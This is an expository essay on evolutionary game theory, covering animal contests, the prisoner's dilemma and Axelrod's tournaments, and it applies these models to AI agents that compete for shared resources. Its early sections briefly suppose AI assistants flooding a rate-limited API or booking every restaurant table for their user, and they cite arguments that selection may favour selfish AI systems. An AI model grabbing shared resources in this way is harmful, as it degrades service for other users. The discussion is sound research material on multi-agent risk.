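# Competition and cooperation in evolution, and their lessons for the design of AI agents

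## Conflict over resources as a game

Organisms that need the same food, territory or mates compete for them. When two birds meet at a fruiting tree, they may fight until one leaves, one may back off at the sight of the other, or both may feed. Biologists explain which of these happens using evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that treats an inherited behaviour as a strategy in a game and the resulting number of offspring as the payoff. The theory took shape in the early 1970s, and a decade later the political scientist Robert Axelrod drew on it to show how self-interested parties who meet repeatedly can end up helping one another. Computer scientists have since applied it to AI agents, programs that choose actions on behalf of a user or a goal, because two agents often need the same resource, such as processor time, bandwidth or the last table at a restaurant.

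*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a shared API, an interface through which one program requests data or work from another. The API has a cap on traffic, and many AI assistants use it, each for a different user. An assistant can send requests as fast as possible or hold back. If too many don't hold back, the service throttles them all and every user waits longer. The assistants can't negotiate, and they act too often for a person to approve each request. In a similar real case, crawlers collecting training data for language models sent so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some went down, which made them unavailable to the crawlers too.

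Grabbing and holding back are both viable here because the total amount the parties end up with depends on what they do. Fighting and sharing both occur at the tree for the same reason.

### Zero-sum and mixed-motive conflict

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The players have no reason to cooperate, because no outcome is better for both. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a minimum payoff no matter what the opponent does. An engineer can therefore build a strong player without knowing who its opponent will be.

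In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly clash and partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues put virtually all real strategic interactions in this class. They use "conflict" for any outcome of such a game where someone could be made better off without making anyone else worse off, which includes wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake. One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is slightly more convenient for that user, but if every assistant does it, nobody can book a table.

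Whether a dispute is zero-sum can depend on which outcomes we count. When two animals compete for a carcass that only one can eat, the dispute is zero-sum if we count only the food. But a fight may also injure either animal, so both could gain from settling the dispute without fighting.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of mixed motives. Two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (give up some of their own payoff to help the other) or defect (not help). Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

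| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| **Defect** | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation to defect, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition matters when the same pair plays repeatedly, because without it the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating. With the usual numbers, the two players together get 6 from a round of mutual cooperation and 5 from a round in which one exploits the other.

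If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 instead of 3, and if the other player defects, it yields 1 instead of 0. Defection is better in either case, so game theorists say that it *dominates* cooperation. (Defect, defect) is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Each player therefore gets 1 when both could have had 3, and greater intelligence would not help, because neither has made a mistake.

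Other games are more favorable to cooperation. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so each hunter does best by cooperating if the other does. Hochberg explains in *Complexity in the Evolution of Cooperation* that such games can have cooperative equilibria because the payoffs already provide the incentive to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, that incentive has to come from something else, and much of the later theory concerns its possible sources.

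The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest case of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. The incentive to defect tends to grow with the size of the group. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues use, each cooperator gives up one unit, and the organiser doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. Each player ends with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does. But a player's own contribution returns half a unit to that player in a group of four, and less than a hundredth of a unit in a group of 256.

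### Reproduction in place of reasoning

In evolutionary game theory, individuals inherit a strategy, play it, and leave offspring in proportion to its payoff. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common without any player comparing options or working out a best reply, so the theory can apply even to bacteria.

Evolution can be treated as a game because how well a trait does depends on how common it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces this idea to R. A. Fisher, who used it in 1930 to explain why the sexes are about equally numerous even in species such as the northern elephant seal, where most males never mate. If females are in the majority, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons gain more grandchildren and the shortage of males shrinks. A surplus of males corrects itself the same way.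 The same mathematics can also describe the spread of beliefs and norms, which don't depend on genes.

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into wide use the concept that now anchors the field, the evolutionarily stable strategy. This is a strategy that, once common, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. Write E(a, b) for the payoff to a player of strategy a who meets strategy b. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, one of these holds:

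- E(σ, σ) > E(μ, σ), or
- E(σ, σ) = E(μ, σ) and E(σ, μ) > E(μ, μ).

While μ is rare, almost everyone's opponent plays σ, so a strategy's success depends mainly on how well it does against σ. The occasional meetings with μ matter only if the two strategies do equally well against σ. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium with itself, but not every strategy that is a Nash equilibrium with itself is evolutionarily stable. For example, in a game with two strategies, A and B, two A players might each receive a payoff of 2, while players in any other pairing each receive 1. A population of B players is at a Nash equilibrium because a lone player gains nothing by switching to A. But when two A players meet, they receive more than anyone else, so A spreads.

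In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is an evolutionarily stable strategy because a defector earns 1 against another defector, while a cooperator earns 0. Cooperation is not stable, since a defector among cooperators earns 5 and the cooperators earn 3 with each other. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

Stability analysis identifies the mixes of strategies at which a population can stay. Describing how a population reaches such a mix requires a rule for how the mix changes. The usual rule is the replicator dynamics, under which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common. When generations are discrete, a strategy's share of the next generation is its current share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff.

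In a large population with 90% cooperators, where individuals meet at random and payoffs alone determine how many offspring they have, a cooperator earns 3 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 2.7. A defector earns 5 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 4.6. The population average is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89, so the cooperators' share in the next generation is 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 84%. Repeating the calculation gives 75%, then 63%, then 48%, and by the eighth generation fewer than one in a hundred cooperates. If individuals also had some offspring regardless of the game, the cooperators' share would still decline, but more slowly. With a share p of cooperators, a cooperator earns 3p and a defector 4p + 1, so the defector always earns 1 + p more.

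As the share of cooperators falls, selection lowers the average payoff from 2.89 towards 1. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) cites Fisher's theorem that mean fitness rises steadily in the absence of mutation. In that simple form, the theorem requires each type's fitness to be independent of the mix of types in the population, but in a social dilemma it depends on that mix.

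*Learning in Multiagent Systems* notes that every Nash equilibrium is a resting point of the replicator dynamics, and that every *stable* resting point is a Nash equilibrium. But a population may never come to rest. In rock-paper-scissors, the shares of the three strategies can cycle indefinitely, a simple relative of the Red Queen dynamics in which rivals keep adapting to each other.

### Three kinds of selection on AI agents

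Researchers disagree about whether these ideas apply to software. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will put AI systems under the same pressures and probably favor selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions are minimal, and that a process can meet them while barely resembling natural selection. Their objection has merit, especially because people use "selection" for at least three different things that happen to AI agents.

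Reinforcement learning makes an agent's rewarded actions more likely. One of its simplest forms, cross learning, keeps a probability xᵢ for each action i. When action i earns a reward r, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent raises xᵢ by αr(1 − xᵢ) and lowers every other probability xⱼ by αrxⱼ, where α is the learning rate. The expected change in xᵢ is αxᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where rᵢ is the mean reward for action i and r̄ is the mean over all actions. This is the replicator dynamics, with one agent's action probabilities in place of population shares. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states that, for two players, the learners' path converges to that of the replicator dynamics as α shrinks to zero. Two such learners in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma will drift into defection just as the population did.

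The equivalence holds only under certain conditions. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* recovers the standard replicator equation only for agents that have perfect memory and learn far more slowly than they play. The equivalence is not guaranteed to hold for large neural networks trained in big steps. Hammond and colleagues compare training to the growth of a single organism and look for evolution itself in what people do with the finished model.

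Developers keep some AI models and drop others. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) proposes a mapping to evolution in which a new model inherits traits when its makers train it further from a saved copy of an older one, changes in data and training objectives supply the variation, and benchmark scores steer deployment and funding. Unlike selection in a wild population, this process is guided by people with foresight. Boudry and Friederich compare developers to animal breeders, who can run a fierce competition over which dogs get to breed and still produce gentle dogs. Engineers also make large design changes at once and borrow from rival lineages, while natural selection works mostly on small variations passed from parent to offspring.

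In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this the "breeder" scenario and contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which humans no longer control reproduction. They find breeding less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders can judge complex systems only by observed behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

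**Users can spread successful setups by copying each other**, without anyone being in charge. Willis and colleagues simulate 512 users, who each choose a model and give it a general instruction, either selfish or collective. Each user compares payoffs with a random peer, and is more likely to copy the peer's setup the more the peer's payoff exceeds their own. The selection pressure is mild. A user with the worst possible payoff copies one with the best about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for an equally successful peer. Users copy only the setup, and usually even an assistant's own user can't tell what strategy it actually executes.

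Copying of this sort can adapt a population's behaviour to incentives without any agent knowing or reasoning about them. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to populations of twenty agents, all running the same language model with different standing instructions. They replaced agents that went bankrupt with altered copies of profitable ones. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and were not told the payment rule. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When it charged for the length of the output and ignored errors, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. When the experimenters instead removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but it makes it unlikely that copying alone caused the fall to 10%. The experiment did not test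 social dilemmas, because no agent's answer affected another's earnings.

Changing how agents adapt can change even the simplest result above. Defection wins the one-shot game under any rule that spreads whatever earns more for itself, including small-step training and payoff-based copying. But a developer who scored *pairs* of agents on their joint total would keep the cooperators, who earn 6 together. Evolutionary stability guarantees only that a behaviour can resist rare newcomers, whereas a single model update can change the behaviour of a large share of all agents at once. The process also affects how long adaptation takes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare, and that inheriting what individuals have learned removes this dependence on initial rarity. Its agents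 adapt to a random environment, though, not to rivals that are also adapting. Which of biology's findings about fighting, reciprocity and arms races follow from the payoffs alone, and which depend on small mutations, slow generations and no one choosing the parents?

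## How animals settle contests over a resource

Most fights between animals of the same species end without serious injury. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack when an opponent turns and exposes its side. A male that fought without restraint among restrained rivals would win more mates and leave more offspring, so restraint should disappear even if the species suffered. This is a problem for the explanation biologists used to give, that animals hold back for the good of the species because too many would get hurt if they used their weapons freely. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether restraint could benefit the individual.

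Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests in which two animals take turns to use a harmless tactic, use a dangerous one or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, with small adjustments for scratches and time saved. They ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. Two Hawks, which always used the dangerous tactic, averaged −19.5 points each. A Mouse, which fled at the first dangerous move, averaged 19.5 against a Hawk because it left early and unhurt, so Mice would spread among Hawks. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that selection would favor Retaliators, which use the harmless tactic unless attacked and then reply in kind. Two Retaliators averaged 29 points each.

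That conclusion was too strong. Other researchers soon showed that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies, which attack but back off if the opponent hits back, is also stable with these payoffs. Which outcome evolves depends on how the ancestors behaved. Hawk becomes stable if a single blow injures 90% of the time, because striking first is then an advantage. It also becomes stable if retreating is as harmful as an injury, as it would be for an animal that gets only one chance to breed.

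### The Hawk-Dove game

The Hawk-Dove game is a simpler model. Biologists often credit it to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that the paper studied a different model. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) gives the standard payoffs. A Hawk escalates until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. The winner gains V, and an injured animal loses C. Each cell gives the payoff to the animal on the left, with its value for V = 4 and C = 10 in brackets.

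| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 (−3) | V (4) |
| **Dove** | 0 (0) | V/2 (2) |

A Hawk among Doves earns 4 while the Doves earn 2 from each other, so Hawks spread when rare. A Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −3, so Doves spread when rare too. The population settles where both do equally well. If a share p are Hawks, this means

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

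which simplifies to p = V/C. Here 40% are Hawks and both types average 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The same balance arises if every animal escalates 40% of the time.

If all the animals were Doves, they would average 2. Injuries account for the 0.8 difference. Two Hawks meet in 16% of contests and one of them loses 10, an average loss of 1.6 per contest, or 0.8 per animal. So selection on individuals produces some restraint, though less than would be best for the population. When injuries are more harmful, the average is closer to 2. With C = 100, only 4% of the animals are Hawks and the average rises to 1.92.

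If V exceeds C, Hawk is the better choice against either type. The payoffs then have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, and Doves die out just as cooperators do.

### Contests of patience

In some contests, two animals display without risk of injury until one gives up, and both lose time and energy. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, modelled this as a war of attrition over a prize worth v. Each animal has a limit on how much time and energy it will spend. The animal with the higher limit wins, but both spend only as much as the lower limit, because the contest ends when the loser leaves.

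No fixed limit is stable. If every animal has the same limit, an animal that stays slightly longer wins every time. But once the shared limit exceeds v/2, the animals lose more on average than they gain, and one that leaves immediately does better.

The stable strategy is to quit at an unpredictable time. Suppose that, however long the contest has lasted, the opponent has a chance d/v of quitting during the next short stretch of time, where v is the value of the prize and d is the small amount an animal loses by waiting through that stretch. The expected gain from waiting is then d, which equals the loss, so no quitting time is better than any other. With a constant chance of quitting, the most an animal will lose before it quits, x, is exponentially distributed, with density p(x) = (1/v)e^(−x/v) and mean v. About 37% of animals will lose more than the prize is worth if the contest lasts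 that long.

Each animal wins half the time, so its expected prize is v/2. The lower of two such limits also averages v/2, and each animal loses that much in the contest, so the expected net gain is zero. As Maynard Smith explained, v measures only the advantage of winning over losing, such as the energy a loser spends finding another meal, so a net gain of zero doesn't mean that animals burn up all the food they win.

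The model predicts that animals should not reveal how long they will stay, since an opponent could outlast an animal that revealed a low limit. Observations of Siamese fighting fish fit this fairly well. Their contests vary greatly in length, and eventual winners and losers behave alike until near the end. Maynard Smith and Parker also report the predicted distribution of waiting times in male dung flies, which wait at cow pats for females. Females arrive less often as a pat grows stale, but males that leave early and males that leave late have about the same mating success. Many males compete at once at a pat, so the flies are better evidence for the general logic than for the two-animal model itself.

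### Ownership as a way to avoid fighting

Two rational opponents could avoid these losses by tossing a coin, and animals can avoid them by letting ownership settle the contest. Under the strategy biologists call Bourgeois, an animal escalates when it owns the resource and retreats when it is the intruder. If each animal is the owner half the time, it wins half its contests and never fights, which restores the average payoff of 2. Hawks can invade a population of Doves but not this one, where a Hawk would earn 4 against intruders and −3 against owners, an average of 0.5. A Dove would also earn less than 2, averaging 1.

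The convention that owners win works even if owners are no stronger than intruders and don't value the resource more. In theory, the opposite rule, that intruders always win, is just as stable.

In the summer of 1976 Nick Davies ran the best-known test, on speckled wood butterflies near Oxford. Males perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and watch for females. When another male enters, the two spiral upward for a few seconds and the intruder leaves. Davies netted owners, let other males settle and then released the original owners. The newcomer won every time, even after holding the patch for only a minute or two. As a control, he released other owners onto empty patches, which they quickly reoccupied, so capture had not put them off returning. Five times he slipped a second male onto an occupied patch unnoticed. When the two met after both had settled there, they fought far more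 intensely than an owner and an intruder did.

Residents' wins in speckled wood butterfly contests looked like an arbitrary convention, but later studies contradicted that reading. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed fights in Sweden that initially averaged 50 to 85 seconds. Owners that returned to find another male in place usually won, after long battles. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, experimented on two populations and rejected both the arbitrary convention and a rival explanation, that the male warmed by the sun wins. Their results suggest that more aggressive males accumulate as residents, and that winning makes them more likely to win again.

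Davies now thinks he accepted the convention too quickly. He suggests in Sridhar's interview *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018) that intruders gave up because sunny patches were plentiful and another would soon come free. He also never checked whether the colored marks he used to identify males affected who won. The marks could have mattered, because *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* describes an experiment in which speckled woods with a red mark tended to beat those with a green one.

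An arbitrary rule that the owner wins doesn't explain contests between birds well either. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs describes removing resident pairs and releasing them after other pairs had moved in. The longer the replacements had held the territory, the more likely they were to win. If ownership were purely a convention, holding the territory for a few minutes should count as much as holding it for a few days. A bird that has learned its way around a territory has more to lose, which would explain the difference.

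Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, found a flaw in the theory. The model treats the value of the resource (V) and the harm from losing a fight (C) as fixed, but both depend on how other animals behave. If all intruders respect ownership, an owner keeps its territory for a long time, which raises V. An animal without a territory may then never breed, so it has little to lose by fighting, which lowers C. When territories last a long time, are needed for breeding and rarely fall vacant, V exceeds C and intruders stop respecting ownership. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It applies to any rule under which some animals always lose, including one that always favors the larger adult. A rule that favors the older animal can be stable, because young animals can expect to benefit from it later.

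Davies's butterflies avoid the problem because their patches vanish within hours and new ones keep appearing. Ownership conventions are therefore most plausible where little is at stake in each dispute. I would not expect them to settle who holds a scarce, lasting resource, and biologists have found few if any clear cases where they do.

### Judging an opponent's strength

Contestants usually differ in strength, and the weaker one benefits from finding this out before it gets hurt. Suppose the prize is worth V, an injury does harm C, and the stronger animal would win an all-out fight with probability x. The weaker one expects to gain (1 − x)V − xC by fighting, so it should retreat if this is negative. If V is 10 and C is 5, it should retreat when its chance of winning is below one in three. Differences in strength can therefore prevent fights even when V is greater than C.

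In 1974 Geoffrey Parker proposed that the harmless phase of a contest evolved to reveal which animal would win a dangerous fight. On this view, contests escalate mainly when the animals are too evenly matched for the harmless phase to settle them. Maynard Smith and Parker worked through an example with a prize of 10 and penalties of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for losing successive rounds. If the stronger animal wins 95% of rounds, the loser should quit after one round. If it wins 70%, the weaker animal should persist until it loses the third round. Between equals, losing a round reveals nothing, and 72% of animals keep going for four rounds.

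In 1983, Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled animal contests as a sequential assessment game. Each exchange gives both animals a noisy sample of their relative strength, so their estimates improve as the contest continues. An animal gives up once it has strong enough evidence that it is the weaker one. Later versions of the model predict that contests should begin with displays that involve little effort or risk but reveal little, and move on to more demanding and more revealing ones if neither animal gives up. Contests between males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala* broadly follow this pattern.

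Contests between red deer stags also proceed in phases. The stags roar at each other, then walk in parallel, and finally lock antlers. Many contests can end before that last phase because a weak stag can't produce a strong stag's roar, which makes the roar a reliable sign of size or strength. But some species show no clear phases, and Leimar and McNamara note that animals may often learn more about their own condition than about how they compare with an opponent.

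A signal that is easy to fake loses its value. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a feature that makes an animal look bigger than it is, such as a mane, will spread if rivals can't detect the bluff. Rivals that can detect it may then gain an advantage, though not necessarily when injuries are serious, because challenging a bluffer can start a real fight. Signals of motivation are harder to explain, since any animal can act determined. Enquist argued that such threats can still be honest if exaggerating risks an attack from a highly motivated opponent. More motivated birds do tend to use stronger threats, but no model accounts for the long sequences of different threats that birds produce.

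In *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games*, Scheutz tested signals among simulated agents that foraged, reproduced and contested food. Agents that always fought died out against every other type. The most successful agents signaled how willing they were to fight and gave way unless their own signal was higher than their opponent's. They also became more willing after a loss and less willing after a win, so they roughly took turns. But agents with a poor fighting strategy could beat most other types if they avoided each other and sought out different types.

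### Fighters among cooperators and defectors

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out open fighting, since a defector only withholds help. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) added fighting as a third strategy in a simulation of 10,000 agents on a grid, each interacting with its four neighbors. Two cooperators earned 1 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned b, a value between 1 and 2, and the cooperator earned nothing. Whenever a fighter was involved, both sides staked part of their accumulated resources and the winner took the loser's stake. In the main runs, an agent that staked twice as much as its opponent won about 58% of the time. Agents lost a tenth of their resources every round and tended to copy richer neighbors.

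Fighters died out when agents staked less than about 40% of their resources, split across that round's contests. At higher stakes, fighters and cooperators survived together while defectors disappeared, even at some levels of temptation (b) where defectors would otherwise have dominated. With a stake of 70%, this continued up to a b of about 1.8. Above that, cooperation eventually collapsed and resources dwindled to nothing, because only encounters with cooperators created wealth.

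Fighters survived only when poorer agents had a good chance of winning contests. Cooperators were richer on average, so when wealth had more influence on the outcome, they won too often for fighters to persist. The model shows that predation on the rich can suppress free-riding, but it is of little use for understanding restraint, because its agents can't back down from a fighter and losers give up a stake rather than risk injury.

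### When animals fight to the death

Animals of some species fight without restraint. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony, even though they are probably related. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig fight dangerously over the females there. Males suffer worse injuries in fig wasp species where fewer females emerge per fig. Male bowl and doily spiders risk lethal fights over females' webs, which are hard to find.

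Leimar and McNamara conclude that lethal fighting evolves when the current prize is large compared with what the animal could expect from the rest of its life. On this account, the original emphasis on retaliation was misplaced, because honeybee queens fight even though their rivals retaliate. The evolution of weapons fits this pattern. Horns and antlers have often become larger and better suited to display and pushing, while queens' stings and fig wasps' jaws have become efficient at killing.

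When two animals are equally strong, restraint is the better strategy only if an injury would harm an animal more than the prize would benefit it. A clearly weaker animal may do better to retreat even when an injury would be less harmful than that. Either way, restraint depends on the risk of injury, which matters little to an animal with no other chance to breed. Neither a visible difference in size or ownership nor an honest signal of its rival's strength will deter such an intruder. Evenly matched rivals with good chances of breeding later may still have to fight to find out which should give way, if they have no visible difference and no signal that the weaker one can't fake.

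## Reciprocity and Axelrod's tournaments

Restraint can benefit both parties even when neither risks injury, provided they will meet again. Each can then return the other's help, or withhold help if the other did. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. Its standard model is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same pair plays the game repeatedly.

Repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both players know that they will play exactly 200 rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one, because no later round remains for reward or punishment. Both therefore expect a defection in round 200 whatever they do in round 199, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 199 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) therefore studied players who never know which round is the last.

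The continuation probability, w, is the chance that another round follows the current one. A pair plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or ten when w = 0.9. A player who gets 1 point in every round can expect 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w) points in total.

Defection dominates in the one-shot game, but in the repeated game no strategy is best against every opponent if w is high enough. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect every time. But if a player cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever, the best reply is to cooperate throughout, provided w is above 1/2.

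### When tit for tat resists invasion

Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In a population where everyone uses it, each player earns R per round, or R/(1 − w) in total. A newcomer can earn more only by defecting at some point. Tit for tat responds only to the last move, so any sequence of moves that works against it once will work again. Axelrod showed that only two repeated sequences need checking.

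A newcomer who always defects earns T once and P from then on. This is no improvement if

T + wP/(1 − w) ≤ R/(1 − w), or w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A newcomer who alternates, defecting first, earns T, S, T, S and so on. This is no improvement if

(T + wS)/(1 − w²) ≤ R/(1 − w), or w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit for tat resists every invader if both conditions hold, so

w ≥ max[(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)].

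With the usual payoffs the two fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3. At that threshold, a pair plays three rounds on average. The table gives a newcomer's expected total against tit for tat.

| Newcomer's moves | w = 0.9 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Always defect | 14 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 26.3 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

This kind of stability is weaker than evolutionary stability. It means only that no newcomer can earn *more* against tit for tat than tit for tat earns against itself. A player who always cooperates earns just as much, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance.

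Axelrod proved that any strategy that is ever the first to cooperate is stable only if w is high enough, while always defecting is stable at any w. To be stable, a strategy that never defects first must also have some chance of responding to its partner's first defection.

In the First World War, small units that faced each other across the same trenches for months often avoided doing much harm as long as the other side did the same. Retaliation didn't have to be one for one. A British officer who took over a quiet sector from the French learned that they fired two shots for every one that came over, but never fired first. Cooperation can collapse when the parties expect few future dealings. Once a manufacturer is close to bankruptcy, even its best customers start refusing to pay, citing defects or late delivery.

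### How reciprocity gets started

A single reciprocator among defectors does slightly worse than they do. At w = 0.9, a defector earns 10 points against another defector. A tit for tat player against a defector earns nothing in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 9. But two tit for tat players earn 30 each against each other.

Suppose a few reciprocators arrive together and a share p of their meetings are with each other. They average 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds the defectors' 10 if p is above 1/21, or just under 5%. With the usual payoffs, the general threshold is (1 − w)/(3 − w), which is 20% at w = 0.5 and below 0.2% when the median match lasts 200 rounds.

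The calculation assumes that reciprocators are too rare to affect the defectors' average, but meet each other more often than they would by chance. As reciprocators become more common, they need less of this clustering. At w = 0.9, once they make up more than 1 in 17 of the population, they do better than defectors even if everyone meets at random.

Defectors can't in turn invade a population of reciprocators by clustering the same way. They would earn 14 from each reciprocator and 10 from each other, while the reciprocators would earn 30 from each other. Axelrod compares this asymmetry to a ratchet.

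In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton applied the theory to organisms from bacteria to birds. Reciprocity requires organisms that can tell partners apart and respond to what each has done. Relatives living near one another could form the first cluster of cooperators. Some of the applications were speculative, such as the idea that a parasite might exploit its host slowly while it is alone there, and much faster once a second parasite moves in.

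### The first tournament

Axelrod wanted to know which strategies do well against a variety of opponents, because tit for tat's stability among its own kind doesn't show that it does. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs to a tournament, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The fourteen entries came from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against Random, which cooperated half the time. Axelrod ran every match five times and ranked the programs by their average points per match. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200.

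The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, the shortest program, which won with an average score of 504. The top eight entries averaged from 472 to 504 and were all what Axelrod calls *nice*, meaning that they never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. The best of the other entries averaged 401.

Nice programs scored about 600 points against each other, so their order depended on their scores against the other programs. The most important of these opponents was Downing, which estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate after Downing cooperated and after Downing defected, then chose the moves that should score best in the long run. It began with both estimates at one half, as if its own moves made no difference, and therefore defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat's replies soon shifted those estimates, and tit for tat scored 597 in the match. Six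 of the other seven nice programs scored between 158 and 309 against Downing.

Joss played tit for tat, except that it defected a tenth of the time when its partner had just cooperated. In one match against tit for tat, Joss defected without provocation in round 6. The two programs then took turns defecting, each copying the other's last move. In round 25 Joss again defected without provocation, which led both programs to defect in all of the remaining 175 rounds. Joss finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236.

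Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive for their own good. Tit for two tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, would have won. Axelrod had sent it to entrants as a sample program to show them the format, but nobody submitted it. Downing would also have won, with an average score of 542, if it had started from more optimistic estimates.

### The second tournament

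Axelrod sent this analysis to the entrants in a second tournament, which he described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He received 62 entries from six countries, many from computer hobbyists. The rules gave each match a 0.346% chance of ending after each round, so nobody could plan for the last round. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Only Rapoport submitted tit for tat, and it won again, with 434.7 points per match to the runner-up's 433.9.

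Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which came 24th because other entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One of these, Tester, defected in the first round to test its opponent's response. If its opponent ever defected, Tester cooperated once and then played tit for tat. Otherwise it soon defected every other round, which tit for two tats never punishes. But Tester came only 46th, since many opponents retaliated. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice.

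To check how much the result depended on the mix of entries, Axelrod recalculated the scores six times, each time giving a different type of opponent five times as much weight. Tit for tat won five of these hypothetical tournaments and came second in the sixth, behind a program that had originally finished 49th.

Axelrod also simulated later generations using the replicator dynamics. By generation 50, the programs from the bottom third of the ranking had almost disappeared. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weak opponents. Those opponents then died out, and Harrington had died out too by generation 1,000. Tit for tat led throughout, but the simulation could not show whether a strategy that nobody had submitted would have displaced it.

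Axelrod's advice to players was to be:

- nice (don't defect first),
- provocable (answer a defection promptly),
- forgiving (return to cooperation afterwards),
- non-envious (don't try to do better than your partner), and
- simple (let your partner see that cooperating with you pays).

### Winning without outscoring anyone

Tit for tat won both tournaments even though it can never score more than its opponent in a match. Two players' scores in a round differ only if one defects and the other cooperates, in which case the defector scores T − S, or 5 points, more. Tit for tat defects only in the round after its opponent does, so over a whole match it defects exactly as often as its opponent, or one time fewer if the opponent defects in the final round. It therefore either ties or loses by 5 points, and it lost by 5 to Joss.

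A tournament adds up the points from every match, so a program can win by helping both sides score well in its matches. In the first tournament, an entry by the sociologist Scott Feld outscored twelve of its fourteen opponents and tied with the other two, but it came eleventh, with an average of 328 points. It beat tit for tat by 285 to 280 in a match where each could have scored 600.

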